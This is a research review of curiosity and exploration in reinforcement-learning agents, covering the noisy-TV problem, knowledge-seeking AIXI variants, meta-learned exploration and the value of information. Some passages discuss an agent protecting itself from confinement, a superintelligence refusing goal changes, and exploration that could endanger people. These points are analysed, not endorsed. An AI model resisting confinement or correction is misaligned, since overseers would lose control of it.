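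*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) measured how much randomness harms an agent rewarded for raw prediction error, using a grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells were predictable, and each of the others produced 200 new coin tosses on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the agent's average error on the predictable cells was still 7.11. The lowest possible error on the coin tosses is 7.07, so the agent predicted the learnable cells about as poorly as if they were random.

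The other bonuses are less vulnerable, to different degrees. Counting visits to locations solves the problem, but counting distinct images does not, because every screen of static is a new image. A 2017 approach predicts only the features of the scene that the agent can affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how agents of this kind failed once they could change the channel. In random network distillation, the target always gives the same output for the same picture, so the error can in principle fall to zero. A television that never repeated a picture might still keep the agent watching until the predictor had learned what all static has in common.

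Rewarding learning progress avoids the trap more directly, because an agent can't get better at predicting static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tested a modern version on sequences of handwritten digits, some predictable and some random. The bonus fell to zero for both kinds after about 150 steps. An earlier method designed to resist noise took about 400 steps, and before then its bonuses for the two kinds differed enough to draw an agent towards the random sequences for a while.

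Static also provides no information gain, but few agents can calculate that gain exactly. In *MetaCURE*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) approximated it with two predictors in meta-reinforcement learning, where the agent must work out which of many related tasks it is facing. Both predictors receive what the agent has seen so far, and the second is also told which task it is. The agent's exploration bonus is the first predictor's error minus the second's. Information about the task doesn't help predict static, so the errors cancel. In a noisy region of the test environment, the second predictor's average error was 1.312, but the bonus averaged −0.006, and the agent stopped going there.

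Lidayan and colleagues instead changed how the bonus adds up. They start with a potential $\phi$, a score for how much the agent has discovered, such as the number of places it has visited. At each step, they pay it

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

where $h_t$ is the agent's history so far and $\gamma$ the discount factor. When the discounted payments are added together, the middle terms cancel and leave $\gamma^T\phi(h_T) - \phi(h_0)$ after $T$ steps. If $\phi$ has an upper limit, the first term shrinks towards zero, so over a long enough life the total comes to the same whatever the agent does. The payments still guide it while it learns. Lidayan and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ also never decreases, the agent can't settle on behaviour that earns bonuses at the expense of the real reward. They rewrote a prediction-error bonus in this form to combat the noisy-television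 problem. A drive built this way is temporary in its effects, because it speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best in the end.

### Agents that want only knowledge

Some theorists have instead removed the agent's task. The usual theoretical model of a maximally intelligent agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, considers every computable hypothesis about its world, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans to maximize its reward. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proposed a variant of AIXI that needs no rewards or teacher because its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible.

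The first version of the agent sought observations that it considered improbable. This works in a world without chance, where each surprise rules out some hypotheses, but randomness causes the television problem, because noise stays improbable however long the agent watches it. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter fixed this in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) by making the agent seek information gain, the expected fall in its uncertainty about which world it is in. They proved that the new agent doesn't treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it never takes. In a simulated world in *AIXIjs* (2017), agents that sought improbable observations kept watching a source of noise, while the agent that sought information gain ignored it.

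*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that knowledge-seeking agents don't have to weigh exploration against exploitation. A reward-seeker can reasonably give up on a good lever after one unlucky pull, while a knowledge-seeker would keep pulling for as long as it expected to learn more from that lever than from anything else. Both could reason equally well, so reasoning ability alone doesn't determine whether an agent values knowledge. That counts against the drive claim as a law about all minds, though it also shows that a very intelligent agent can have a curiosity drive. The evidence consists of proofs and toy experiments, because these agents start from an uncomputable prior and no computer can run them in full.

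A love of knowledge wouldn't make such an agent harmless either. Orseau and colleagues' agent avoids traps it can't escape, presumably because it could learn little more inside one, so it has a reason to protect itself from anyone who might confine it. It also wouldn't necessarily look after people it found interesting. In a note to *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares says that keeping humans around isn't the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive. The television problem supports a more general doubt, because what interests a curious machine depends on the formula for its curiosity, and under one natural formula nothing interests it more than static.

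### How selection for success can produce a drive

Engineers write exploration bonuses on purpose, but a drive can also arise without anyone intending it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated two things that reinforcement learning usually treats as one: the success by which an outsider judges an agent, and the reward from which the agent learns. Evolution judges animals by their offspring, but animals learn from hunger, pain and pleasure. The best reward $r^*$ is whichever one makes the agent most successful over its lifetime,

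$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h_r)\big]$$

where $h_r$ is the life of an agent that learns from reward $r$, and $F$ measures its success. Nothing in the definition requires $r^*$ to resemble $F$.

In Singh and colleagues' main experiment, an agent moved around a 6 × 6 grid with two boxes. It could eat only by finding a closed box, opening it and eating at once, before the food escaped. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions and judged them by the number of meals the agent ate. The rewards depended on whether the agent was hungry and whether each box was open, half open or closed. In one condition, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best reward function still made opening boxes more rewarding than most other things a hungry agent could do (−0.01 for a half-open box, against −0.05). Agents with this reward function learned to open boxes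 before there was any food, and ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as it appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to learn to use the boxes after food appeared.

The drive had to be the right strength. In another grid, the agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty, but drinking didn't count towards success. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on eating alone penalised thirst. But when a reward function made not being thirsty too attractive, the agent drank a great deal and didn't eat often enough.

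So selection for success can make an activity rewarding in itself, even while it brings no success. But the liking that emerged in the first grid was specifically for opening boxes. The search couldn't have produced a general love of discovery, because none of the 54,000 candidates rewarded discovery in general.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, used a more general drive and varied the agent's ability. A simulated bird hunted worms in three dead-end corridors, and whenever it ate one, a new worm appeared at the end of another corridor. Besides the reward for eating, the bird could get a reward for doing things it hadn't done lately. This second reward was $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The experimenters found the best mixture of the two rewards for each planning depth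 from 0 to 9 steps ahead.

The drive's benefit rose and then fell to nothing as the bird's planning improved. A bird that couldn't plan acted randomly, so no reward could help it. A bird that could plan 8 or more steps ahead could always find a path to the worm, so a reward for eating was already the best possible. Between these extremes, the extra reward helped a lot, and some birds that had it ate at least as much as birds without it that could plan two steps further. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without any limits would never gain from a reward that differed from its designer's goal.

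But planning depth is only one kind of ability. In the second experiment, the bird could plan without limit but couldn't see a worm until it was on the same square, and it didn't remember which corridors it had checked. Rewarded only for eating, it got stuck and found less than one worm in 100,000 steps. A bird moving randomly ate about 60 in 10,000. With the best mixture of rewards, which weighted novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating, the bird ate about 745. A bird that remembered where it had looked, and used that memory to plan, ate about 1,153. A novelty drive therefore stays useful throughout the life of a bird that forgets where it has looked, however far ahead it can plan.

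Selection can also favour the opposite of curiosity. In a third environment, the bird couldn't tell apart the two squares of a dark room, and its model of the room never became accurate. The best reward gave a small weight to trying new things and a large negative weight to places the bird predicted badly. With this reward, the bird walked the long way round and ate about 895 worms in 10,000 steps, compared with 138 when rewarded only for eating.

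These are tiny worlds, and only the first experiment varied how far ahead the agent could plan. That experiment measured how much a drive helped, not whether an agent would lose a drive it no longer needed. Such a drive may persist if nothing selects against it.

### Whether a superintelligence would keep the drive

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely not have a separate drive for curiosity. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that calculating the value of information, even for facts with no foreseeable use, would serve a superintelligence better than human curiosity, which evolved long before science. For example, many students enjoy the story that Thor throws lightning bolts but are bored by the far more useful mathematics of lightning.

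An AI that began with a curiosity drive might therefore replace it. Whatever its other goals, its resources are limited, and the drive would waste some of them on useless puzzles. The AI also would not add such a drive just for the pleasure of having one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to taking a pill that makes people delight in opening car doors. People already open car doors when they need to, and the pill might only make them open and close the doors for no reason.

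This argument is strongest for a mind that has never valued discovery for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some minds might. Large language models may come to value useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, and an AI that was rewarded early on for exploring might develop its own instincts and desires about information. These would still be drives, though Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to differ from human curiosity.

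The concession matters more than they suggest, because their own reasoning implies that the drive would then survive. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes and refuses to become a happier mind with other goals, since it would then make fewer cubes. By the same logic, an AI that truly valued discovery would refuse to become a mind that investigated things only when they were useful, since it would then discover less. The prediction that calculation will replace drives therefore applies to an AI that feels drawn to novelty without valuing it. If training produces an AI that values discovery, that AI would have no reason to give up the drive for the sake of efficiency.

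Another objection is that no real system can do the calculation. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* says that every reinforcement learning agent in practice has limited computation, limited data or a limited way of representing the world. A superintelligence would have limits too. If each step has 40 possibilities, a computer a million times faster than another can plan less than four steps further in the same time. A superintelligence would therefore still need shortcuts, and in Sorg and colleagues' experiments, limited agents did better with a built-in drive.

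But an agent can use a shortcut without valuing it for its own sake. Chess players estimate that a rook is worth five pawns because they can't calculate every game to the end, but they readily give up the rook when they see a checkmate. The simulated bird couldn't treat novelty this way because the experimenters had written it into the reward, which the bird couldn't revise. An AI that could examine its own shortcuts would be more like the chess player, at least where it could tell that a shortcut was misleading. So limits on computation make rules of thumb about exploration very likely, but they don't show that an AI would come to care about exploring for its own sake.

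A commenter on Soares's post grants that a superintelligence could plan its way into behaving curiously, but asks how it became a superintelligence. While it was still a weak learner, it might have needed a drive to practise and improve, and that drive could have stayed. Another commenter replies in effect that machines can get around the limits that make curiosity useful to animals. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's skills into its brain, whereas a robot cat could start with everything that earlier robot cats had learned. A large population of robots could even explore well without any curious members, if each kept acting on a different hypothesis and all of them learned from the ones that succeeded. Machines can also study what people have already found out, and people found out much of it because they were curious.

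## When training for reward alone produces exploration

Sorg and colleagues included a novelty drive in their simulated bird's reward. Since 2016, researchers have trained neural networks that learn to explore even though they are rewarded only for succeeding at their tasks.

### How a network can learn to explore

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, described the same basic method, now usually called RL². It involves learning at two speeds. Training slowly changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to what it sees. The network also has a memory, which changes at every step as it sees its latest action and reward. The training program gives it a new task, such as a row of levers with unknown rates, and lets it play many rounds. The memory carries over from round to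 round, and the program clears it only when the task changes. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to increase

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_m\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\Big]$$

where $m$ is a randomly chosen task and $R_i$ is the reward in round $i$.

Anything the network finds out in the first round can increase this total only by increasing later rewards. The best lever differs from task to task, so a network that uses its early pulls to find it will collect more than one that always pulls the same lever. The formula therefore favours exploration even though it includes no bonus for it. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as an implicit need to explore. After training, the researchers freeze the weights, so the network can adapt to a new task only through its memory.

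With ten levers and 100 pulls, Duan and colleagues' network earned an average of 83.5, compared with 82.8 for an approximation to Gittins's rule and 49.9 for random play. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9, less than the approximation's 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to copy the approximation's moves, and it did as well as the approximation. So the network was capable of the better strategy, but training for reward hadn't produced it.

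Wang and colleagues tested whether a network would give up immediate reward for information. The network had five pulls on a set of eleven levers. One lever gave a reward of 5 and nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the lever that gave 5. On the first pull, this informative lever gave 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for a random choice among the others. But pulling it once and then the best lever four times gives an average total of 20.55, compared with 11 for trying the other levers one by one until the best turns up and then staying with it. The network learned to pull the informative lever once and then the lever it identified.

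### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) applied the method on a much larger scale at DeepMind in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. Their agent, AdA, acts in a simulated 3D world where objects can vanish or turn into others when they meet. In one test task, AdA must hold a black cube, which it first has to make by combining other objects. One combination produces the cube and another destroys the ingredients, and AdA has to find out which is which. It tries combinations in its first attempts and, once one works, makes the cube faster in later attempts.

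On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA's score rose with practice about as steeply as the scores of human players who had trained on the controls. It couldn't solve some tasks that people could, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which rarely came up in training.

AdA received reward only for reaching its goals, but the choice of its training tasks involved something like curiosity. A separate program favoured tasks in which AdA's predictions of its own future reward were still wrong on its last attempt. This resembles a prediction-error bonus, except that it affected which tasks AdA practised, not how much reward it received. AdA did much worse without a program to select suitable tasks.

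Larger versions of AdA scored higher, and their advantage grew with the number of attempts. The score measured only the last attempt, not how much they had explored, so this suggests they explored more efficiently or made better use of what they found. Size alone wasn't enough, because a large version trained from scratch did worse than one less than a tenth of its size. The large version did better only if it began by imitating a smaller trained agent.

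### Three proposed conditions

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed that this kind of learning requires three conditions. The environment must have recurring structure, so that what an agent learns early is still useful later. The agent must have enough memory to use what it learned. And training must have a long enough horizon to credit an early action with the later rewards it makes possible.

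Rentschler and Roberts trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, with deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the future reward from each action and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. One task was a choice among three levers. The other was Frozen Lake, a game in which the agent crosses a small grid to a goal while avoiding holes, and earns more for a faster crossing. After each episode (one pull or one attempted crossing), the levers or grid might change. The researchers varied how long a set of levers or a grid lasted on average, how much the agent could remember, and whether training counted rewards from later episodes.

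In the table, a score of 1 means playing as well as a player that already knows the best strategy, and 0 means playing no better than random. Memory is measured in tokens, the units a language model reads as input.

| Training condition | Three levers | Frozen Lake |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30 episodes per task, 1,024 tokens, later episodes count | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 episodes per task | 0.509 | 0.441 |
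| 3 episodes per task | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 episode per task | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| 256-token memory | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128-token memory | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64-token memory | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32-token memory | −0.052 | – |
| Later episodes don't count | no appreciable fall | 0.408 |

For comparison, Thompson sampling scored 0.614 on the levers under the conditions in the first row. This standard strategy keeps a range of plausible values for each lever, draws a value at random from each range and pulls the lever with the highest draw. It often tries levers whose values are uncertain, because a wide range sometimes produces a high draw. As Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge, it is designed for long runs, so other strategies can beat it in short ones.

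The results support the first two conditions. When the task changed after every episode, the agent did no better than chance on the levers, since nothing it learned could help it later. The agent also needed enough memory to hold what it had learned, which took more tokens in Frozen Lake because each crossing involved many steps. More memory than that didn't necessarily help, since the best score on the levers came with 256 tokens.

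The evidence that the agent explored Frozen Lake is less clear. In a sample grid, it spent 85% of its time in the first three episodes on two squares, the start and the one below it, though Rentschler and Roberts describe its early play there as wide exploration. From the eighth episode on, it spent 73% of its time on those two squares. It learned to avoid the holes and sometimes reached the goal. In other runs, agents wasted time walking into walls, or found the goal by chance and stopped exploring.

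### Exploring without a horizon

Rentschler and Roberts had expected exploration to disappear when training ignored later episodes. In Frozen Lake the score fell by about two-fifths, but on the levers it hardly changed. They attribute the lever result to what they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. A network that predicts immediate reward would normally learn each lever's average, which leaves nothing to sample. But they suggest that a transformer such as Llama can produce estimates that vary almost randomly with the details of a long history. Choosing the highest estimate would then work much like Thompson sampling. To support this, they ran the agent repeatedly on the same levers after different random histories. Its first choices varied from run to run, and later ones became more consistent.

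The behavior also fits a simpler explanation, that the agent cares only about its next reward. If the levers' chances of giving a reward are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an untried lever has an expected reward of 1/2, while one that failed on its only pull has an expected reward of 1/3. The agent will therefore switch after that failure, and it can try several levers without giving up reward to learn about them. Duan and colleagues tested a greedy strategy like this. With five levers and 100 pulls, it earned 74.8, compared with 74.7 for Thompson sampling and 78.3 for Gittins's rule. A good score on a few levers is therefore weak evidence of deliberate exploration. Varied first choices don't show deliberate exploration either, because an agent that knows nothing about three levers has to choose arbitrarily.

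On either explanation, the agent gathers information, but training hasn't taught it to do so for the sake of later rewards. Rentschler and Roberts define exploration as choosing actions to acquire information, and this behaviour doesn't clearly meet their definition. They suggest that pseudo-Thompson sampling works less well in Frozen Lake because more distant rewards are harder to estimate.

### How much random play contributed

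All of the agent's training data came from uniformly random actions, so it never had to choose to explore to get that data. Before each test, Rentschler and Roberts also filled the agent's memory with records of random play. They don't specify whether this play took place in the environment the agent was about to face. If it did, the agent started with information about its task that it hadn't needed to explore to get. If it didn't, the records may still have provided the variation that pseudo-Thompson sampling needs.

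Earlier agents also had some help exploring. When Wang and colleagues trained their network on levers, they added a term that favoured varied actions, then gradually reduced it to zero.

It seems reasonable to call the exploration in these experiments "emergent" in the sense that nobody wrote the strategy into the agent. The agent learned from random play to favour informative actions and to switch to the best option once it had found it, and random play does neither. But the agent relied on data that random play had already gathered, so Rentschler and Roberts didn't show that an agent that always took the best option it knew would have started exploring on its own.

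### When reward teaches an agent not to explore

In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) found simple tasks on which RL² fails when it has to learn from its own experience. In one of them, the agent has 100 pulls on ten levers. The first lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The other nine give 0 on average across tasks, but the best of them typically gives about 1.5. In four of five training runs, the agent learned to pull only the first lever, for a total reward of 50. Reducing the first lever's reward to 0 raised the average total from 56.1 to 117.9.

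The agent fails because it has to learn to explore and to return to good levers at the same time. At first it can't reliably return to a good lever after finding one, so exploring lowers its total reward and training teaches it to stop. Once it stops, it no longer finds good levers to practise returning to, so more training doesn't help.

Another of their tasks shows how skilled the agent must be before exploring pays. It moves in the dark around a grid of hidden treasures and traps, whose values are spread evenly between −4 and 2. A new one is therefore worth −1 on average, but one in three is positive, and those are worth 1 on average. Suppose the agent has $N$ later episodes in which to return to a treasure, and manages to do so in a fraction $p$ of them. Its expected gain from investigating a new object is then

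$$-1 + \frac{Np}{3}$$

With nine episodes left, the gain is positive only if $p$ is above 1/3. An untrained agent is unlikely to reach that threshold, so it does better by staying still. Agents trained with RL² rarely moved and scored 0.2. Another method, which added a bonus for novelty and phased it out during training, scored −0.2.

Wang and colleagues' informative lever also required the agent to give up immediate reward, yet their network learned to pull it, seemingly because the clue was worth more. Pulling the lever gives up 0.85 in reward on average, but using the clue brings 3.6 more per pull than choosing blindly among the other ten levers. With four pulls left, the network needs to use the clue only about 6% of the time to make up that loss. The extra term that favoured varied actions probably also helped, by making the network try the lever early in training.

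Norman and Clune's solution, First-Explore, trains two strategies. One learns to earn as much as possible in the current episode. The other learns to explore in ways that help the first earn more in the next episode, so losing reward while exploring doesn't discourage exploration. After training, the researchers work out how many episodes the agent should spend exploring before it switches to earning. First-Explore scored 127.7 on the levers and 2.0 in the dark grid. It also learned to explore a more complex maze, where two of the three standard methods learned to spin on the spot.

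Even here, no one rewards the agent for novelty, but its designers have decided in advance that part of it will explore. This exploration can be dangerous because penalties have little effect on the exploring strategy. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef that might endanger people while trying a new recipe.

### When the emergence claim holds

Training for reward alone can produce exploration if early discoveries stay useful, the agent can remember them, and the training objective includes the rewards they lead to. A short horizon may be enough when ordinary attempts to earn reward also reveal better options. If exploring requires giving up reward, it must start to increase reward before training discourages it, or the agent must get the necessary experience from another source, such as random play.

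Even then, the agent may explore well only in tasks like those it trained on. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on pairs of levers whose chances of giving a reward always added up to one, so that each lever gave information about the other. These networks did worse than others when the levers were unrelated. The number of attempts per task in training matters too. AdA, trained with up to six attempts per task, stopped improving after about 13 attempts, but a version trained with up to 24 kept improving for longer.

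None of these agents had to value information for its own sake, and there is slight evidence that AdA didn't. Its input includes the number of attempts remaining. When it had only one attempt, it scored as well as an agent trained solely on single attempts, so it doesn't seem to have wasted time on experiments that could only have helped later. But Norman and Clune note that AdA apparently always maximised its reward in the current attempt, so it may never have had to give up much reward to explore.

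The First-Explore paper also suggests that, with enough computation and a suitable series of tasks, the method could produce intrinsic motivations, including something like curiosity. One test for such a drive would be to offer a trained agent Wang and colleagues' informative lever on its last pull. Choosing it would mean giving up an average of 0.85 in reward for information the agent could never use.

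## How the worth and the cost of knowledge change as ability grows

An agent that doesn't value knowledge for its own sake will still seek a fact if it expects the benefits of knowing it to outweigh the downsides of learning it. Greater intelligence often increases those benefits or reduces those downsides, which leads such agents to seek more information. If it always did, the scaling claim would be true of how much they explore. But greater intelligence can also leave an agent with no facts worth seeking, and it can increase the downsides of some ways of learning.

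### How ability changes what an answer is worth

The prospector could take a job that paid 60 or dig a claim that was equally likely to hold 100 in gold or nothing. A perfect survey was worth 20 to her. Suppose she now becomes more capable.

She might get the equipment to reach a second claim, which holds 100 exactly when the first is empty, but have time to dig only one. Without a survey she still takes the job, because each claim pays 50 on average. With a survey she always digs in the right place. Or she might learn enough geology to be 95% sure that the first claim holds gold. She would then dig without a survey, and a survey would help only in the 5% of cases where the claim is empty. If she invented something that earned her 100 whatever was underground, she would have no use for a survey.

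| The prospector's situation | Expected result without a survey | With a perfect survey | Worth of the survey |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original choice | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Can also dig the second claim | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| Already 95% sure of gold | 95 | 98 | 3 |
| Can always earn 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A better-paid job can raise or lower the survey's worth. If the job pays 70 instead of 60, the survey's worth falls from 20 to 15. But if she is already 70% sure of gold, the same pay rise increases it from 18 to 21. Better pay improves both what she can get without the survey and what she falls back on if the survey finds no gold. Which effect is larger depends on how likely she thought gold was beforehand.

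Hilton (1981), in *The Determinants of Information Value*, found that some features of an information source, such as its accuracy, affect its value in a consistent direction, but that features of the decision and the decision-maker do not. A prospector who learns to read the same rock samples more accurately can only gain from it. If intelligence only improved how agents interpret evidence, it would therefore never make evidence less valuable. But intelligence also changes what agents already believe and what else they can do.

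Two of the missing rules concern caution and wealth. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* credits Hilton with showing that the value of information has no general relation to how strongly someone dislikes risk, and an earlier author with showing the same for wealth. Suppose the prospector's job pays only 40. If she doesn't mind risk, she prefers to dig and would pay up to 20 for a perfect survey. If she is moderately cautious, the job and the claim look equally good to her, and she would pay about 26. If she is very cautious, she clearly prefers the job and would pay only 18. (These figures assume an exponential utility function, a standard way to model caution.)

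*The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* explains the pattern. Information, measured in utility, is generally worth most when a decision is close, as it was for the prospector at different wages. As the prospector becomes more cautious, she moves closer to indifference and then past it. Growing ability can have the same effect, because it turns some hopeless choices into close ones and some close choices into easy ones.

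### When more ability makes all information more valuable

Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, asked which changes to a decision make every possible piece of information at least as valuable as before, whatever the agent believes at the start. Adding one useful option has this effect only if the agent would choose it in place of just one of the old options. The prospector's second claim meets this condition, because she would dig it only if she were at least 60% sure that the gold was there, and in all those cases she would otherwise have taken the job. The better job does not, because she would take it in place of the old job and also in some cases where she would otherwise have dug.

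Whitmeyer gives the example of a doctor who can leave an injured hand alone or put it in a cast. If she is also allowed to operate on displaced fractures, no test becomes less valuable and some become more valuable. But if the added option is gentle exercises instead of surgery, a weak test that helped her choose between rest and a cast can become worthless. The exercises help a little with a fracture but are worse than rest for a sprain, so if she is unsure, she may prescribe them whatever the test shows.

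De Lara (2026) shows in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* that one decision makes all information at least as valuable as another does if and only if it is equivalent to that other decision plus a separate one, with their payoffs added. The second claim, for example, is equivalent to a side bet that costs the prospector 60 in lost wages and pays 100 if the gold is there. A perfect survey is worth 20 for her original choice and 20 for the bet, or 40 in total.

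So greater ability would make all information more valuable only if it always meant having more decisions to make. To some extent it does, since the head of a shipping company has more to decide than someone with a rowing boat. Whitmeyer also shows that information becomes more valuable when the stakes rise or the same decision recurs. But a capable agent also settles questions it was once unsure about, and finds options so good that the answers to other questions no longer affect its choice.

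Even if all information becomes more valuable, an agent that must spend resources to get it may not acquire more. Whitmeyer proves that with three or more possible states of the world, the agent is guaranteed to acquire more information only in trivial cases. Otherwise it may seek different information instead. For example, a doctor who is newly allowed to operate might stop testing for sprains and start testing for displaced fractures, and the old and new tests can't be ranked by how much they reveal.

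### Why a little information can be worth nothing

The prospector's survey was worth nothing to her at 60% accuracy, 10 at 80% and 20 at 100%. A survey no better than a coin toss is 50% accurate, so the first ten percentage points of improvement are worthless and each one after that is worth 0.5. If each point above 50% costs 0.41, she buys none, because a perfect survey would cost 20.5, more than it is worth. At 0.39 a point, a perfect survey costs 19.5, and she buys all of it. A small fall in price can therefore take an agent from no investigation to a thorough one. An observer might think the agent had suddenly become curious, although its motives had not changed.

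Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first tiny amount of information adds nothing. It barely changes the agent's beliefs, so an agent with a clear preference will make the same choice as before. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2000) explains that agents in this position won't buy information in small quantities and will tend to specialise in producing it. An agent that is indifferent between its options is an exception. If the job paid 50, the agent would be indifferent, and a survey with 51% accuracy would already be worth 0.5.

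The result also depends on how one measures the amount of information. A survey with 60% accuracy provides only about 0.03 bits, since it reduces the prospector's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.97. A 3% chance of a perfect survey also provides 0.03 bits on average, but it is worth 0.6, because a perfect survey is worth 20. Whitmeyer (2024) proves a general version of this in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measuring the amount of information by how far it is expected to change the agent's beliefs. If the agent always gets the most useful information of a given amount, the first amount is always worth something and later amounts never add more than earlier ones. If it gets the least useful information of that amount, the first amount is almost always worthless.

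The value of a small inquiry depends partly on how well the agent chooses its questions. A capable agent that can look for the rare decisive observation has a reason to start investigating in cases where a less capable agent, limited to whatever evidence comes, has none.

### How a search comes to an end

The cheesecake eater in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* has a billion galaxies and uses up one of them searching for a recipe before settling permanently on one. Its search is enormous, covering every technology with the slightest chance of helping, but uses only a billionth of its resources.

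A simple model shows how such a small share can be the right amount. Suppose that the tastiness of new recipes is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the only way to find out how a cake tastes is to eat it. Let $b$ be the score of the best cake so far and $R$ the number of cakes that the agent will eat after the next one. Trying a new recipe is worthwhile if

$$R\,\frac{(1-b)^2}{2} \;>\; b-\tfrac12$$

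The right side is what the agent gives up now by eating an unknown cake, which scores 1/2 on average, instead of its favourite. The term $(1-b)^2/2$ on the left is a new recipe's average improvement on the favourite, counting worse recipes as no improvement, and the agent enjoys this improvement $R$ times.

When $R$ is large, the agent stops searching once it finds a cake within about $1/\sqrt{R}$ of perfect, which takes about $\sqrt{R}$ tries. With a million cakes to eat, it tries about a thousand recipes, or 0.1% of the total. With a trillion, it tries about a million, or 0.0001%. An agent with more resources therefore explores more in total, even though exploration is a smaller share of what it does.

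The search ends because of assumptions about the goal. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a cake's tastiness stays the same once the agent knows it, and that the agent doesn't mind repetition. The model also caps a cake's score at 1. If recipes could improve without limit, the agent might keep finding gains large enough to justify more searching. It would also have to resume its search if the ingredients changed, or if it had rivals that kept learning. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a real superintelligence to want only cheesecake. One with many goals might finish some searches long before others, but intelligence alone would not keep a search going after it stopped being useful.

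### Time, computation and attention

Suppose the prospector's survey takes a year, while the job would pay her immediately. If she values a payment next year at a fraction $\delta$ of the same payment now, waiting is worth $80\delta$. She should wait only if $\delta$ is above 0.75.

Greater speed doesn't necessarily make learning cheaper. An agent that earns $10 an hour gives up $10 if it spends an hour reading a report. If it becomes ten times as fast at everything, it reads the report in six minutes, but it also earns $100 an hour, so the report still costs it $10. And if it has to wait an hour while an experiment runs, it now gives up $100 instead of $10. A faster agent therefore has a reason to work out as much as it can from data it already has, and to do something else while experiments run.

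Thinking also takes time. A chess player can see the whole board and still not know the best move. Another minute of analysis is worthwhile only if it might lead to a move that is better by enough to justify the time. A stronger player often needs less time to see that one move is clearly best, but can also learn more from an extra minute when the position is difficult.

Attention is another limit. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modeled it as a channel that carries a limited number of bits. The agent's actions can depend on what it observes only through this channel. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) explains the hypothesis that the agent receives the signal most valuable for its decision among those that fit through the channel. So a manager who ignores most of the reports on her desk may be making the best possible use of her attention.

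A perfect answer to the prospector's original question takes 1 bit and is worth 20. When she is already 95% sure, a perfect answer takes only 0.29 bits, because there is less left to learn, and it is worth 3, or about 10 per bit. If she had both decisions to make and little attention, she should look first into the one she is less sure about. With more attention, she could look into both. More capacity thus tends to widen the range of things an agent investigates, but the additional things are usually worth less than those it investigated first.

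### The danger of trying everything

Some facts can be learned only by experiment, and some experiments are fatal. In reinforcement learning, theorists often avoid this problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped that assumption and examined agents with a guarantee called asymptotic optimality. An agent has this guarantee in its strong form if, in every environment $\nu$ that a computer could simulate,

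$$V^*_\nu(h_t) - V^\pi_\nu(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability } 1$$

Here $h_t$ is the agent's history up to time $t$, $V^\pi_\nu$ is the future reward it can expect from its way of acting, and $V^*_\nu$ is the most that any way of acting could achieve from the same position. The agent must eventually do as well as possible from wherever it is. This is less demanding than it sounds, because even an agent stuck in a pit can meet the requirement by doing as well as any agent could from there.

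Cohen and colleagues proved that such an agent will, with probability 1, eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. Suppose it keeps coming across a red lever and at some point stops pulling it for good. In some possible environment that has behaved exactly like the real one so far, the next pull would bring the highest possible reward forever. The agent would miss that outcome every time it passed the lever. The guarantee covers every computable environment, so the agent has to keep trying the lever now and then, however badly it has turned out before. The same reasoning applies to any course of action it repeatedly has the chance to take. If each pull has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $n$ pulls is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. When $\varepsilon$ is 1%, this upper limit is about 37% for 100 pulls and 0.004% for 1,000.

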